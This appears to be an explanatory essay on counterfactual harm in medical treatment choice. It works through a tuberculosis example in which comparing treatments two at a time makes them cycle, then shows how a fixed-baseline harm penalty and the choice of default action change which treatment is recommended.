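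Watson and Beckers acknowledge that their approach has an odd consequence. The approach allows outcomes to depend partly on pure chance, so even a complete description of a patient would not determine whether she recovers. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a sugar pill. If the two outcomes are like separate coin tosses, there is a 25% chance that she dies after taking the pill and would have lived without it. The pill is therefore assigned a 25% probability of harm, although it does nothing. By the same calculation, Mueller and Pearl's useless drug, with 90% survival either way, would save 9% of patients and kill 9%, if all the patients were alike. Watson and Beckers suggest choosing λ with this background level in mind. That would help with the arithmetic, but the approach would still count some deaths as harm caused by the sugar pill, which few people would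 accept.

Dawid and Senn object more fundamentally that the outcome a patient would otherwise have had makes sense only if the world is fully deterministic. That seems too strong, since we don't need to know whether the world is deterministic to say that a man shot through the heart would otherwise have lived through the day. Their objection is more plausible for a cancer patient who could have either survived or died. In such a case, there may be no fact about what would have happened for a program to discover.

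### A cycle of tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which would remain even if every counterfactual outcome were known. They imagine two trials in patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet caused illness, and rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), using the rank as the utility.

| Treatment | Outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
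| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant infection (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant infection (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm only patients who go from latent to extensively drug-resistant infection. Half of all patients develop the resistant infection, but up to a sixth of all patients may do so when they would otherwise have died, which leaves them better off. Strong antibiotics therefore harm between a third and a half of patients. A hospital that switches whenever a change helps at least as many people as it harms will adopt them. It will later replace them with weak antibiotics, because the figures for that switch are the same. But weak antibiotics leave between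 two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

Six imaginary patients who fit both trials show how this happens:

| Patient | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and four do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But four also do better without treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the hospital would stop treating and start again. Giving each harmed patient up to twice the weight of each helped one would not prevent this, because every switch helps four patients and harms two.

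Sawant and Stensrud conclude that hospitals should compare expected utilities, which always produce a consistent ranking. The ranking still depends on the value assigned to each outcome. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

### Whether a harm penalty can go in circles

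The hospital in this example counts how many patients are worse off, regardless of how much, and measures harm against a new baseline at each step. The harm penalty that Richens and colleagues propose instead subtracts the size of the harm, measured against one default action.

If no treatment is the default and the ranks serve as utilities, strong antibiotics leave patients 4 and 5 two points worse off each, and weak antibiotics leave patients 2 to 5 one point worse off each. The expected harm is 4/6 in both cases, so both antibiotics score 3.5 − 0.67λ and tie behind no treatment, which scores 3.5. The ranking cannot contain a cycle because each option has a single numerical score.

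Either change alone would have kept the program from cycling between treatments. If it counts the size of harm but still moves the baseline at each step, it switches only when the new treatment raises expected utility by at least λ times the harm. When λ is positive, every switch that harms anyone must raise expected utility, so the program can never return to where it started. If it instead counts the patients harmed but always compares with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm two patients and weak antibiotics harm four, which also gives a consistent ranking.

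The example is therefore a good objection to using counterfactual harm to compare treatments two at a time, but not to the penalty itself. Hospitals might well make this mistake by accident, since new drugs often replace old ones after a trial that compares only the two. A hospital that updates its program after each trial should rescore all the available treatments together.

### Choosing the default action

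Keeping the default fixed prevents cycles, but someone has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo when measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when measuring the harm of a negligent decision. A program that recommends treatments could use either of these as its default, or the best option available.

The same six patients show how much this matters. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, weak antibiotics are standard care, and λ is 3, so each extra point of harm must be offset by at least four extra points of benefit. The table gives total scores for the six patients.

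| Default action | No treatment | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 25 | 18 | 24 | No treatment |
| Standard care (weak antibiotics) | −2 | 30 | 24 | Weak antibiotics |
| Best available (strong antibiotics) | −20 | 0 | 36 | Strong antibiotics |

The patients, drugs and values are the same in every row, and the program recommends whichever option somebody chose as the default. The choice of default matters less when the penalty is smaller. With λ at 1, the program recommends strong antibiotics in all three rows.

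Each default reflects a different view of what a doctor owes a patient. If the default is no treatment, treating someone needs a special justification, but leaving them ill does not. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that this is lopsided, since withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it. The asymmetry makes more sense for a healthy volunteer in a drug trial than for a sick person seeking help in hospital.

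Standard care is closer to what patients expect and to how courts judge doctors. But it protects existing practice, because only a new treatment has to overcome the penalty. Standard care also varies from place to place. If one hospital normally gives weak antibiotics and another has never been able to afford any, the program would recommend weak antibiotics in the first and no treatment in the second, even after a donor had supplied both with every drug.

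Using the best available option as the default avoids both problems, but then the penalty never changes the program's recommendation. The default never counts as harmful, and in this case it also has the highest expected utility, so no other option can score higher at any λ. This default is more useful for reviewing a past decision, where comparing the outcome with it shows what the patient lost by not getting the best treatment.

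No trial can settle which default is right. A hospital committee should choose one for each kind of decision and give its reasons before anyone sees how that default affects the recommended treatment. The program could also calculate the scores under the other defaults and show the doctor when the recommendation would change.
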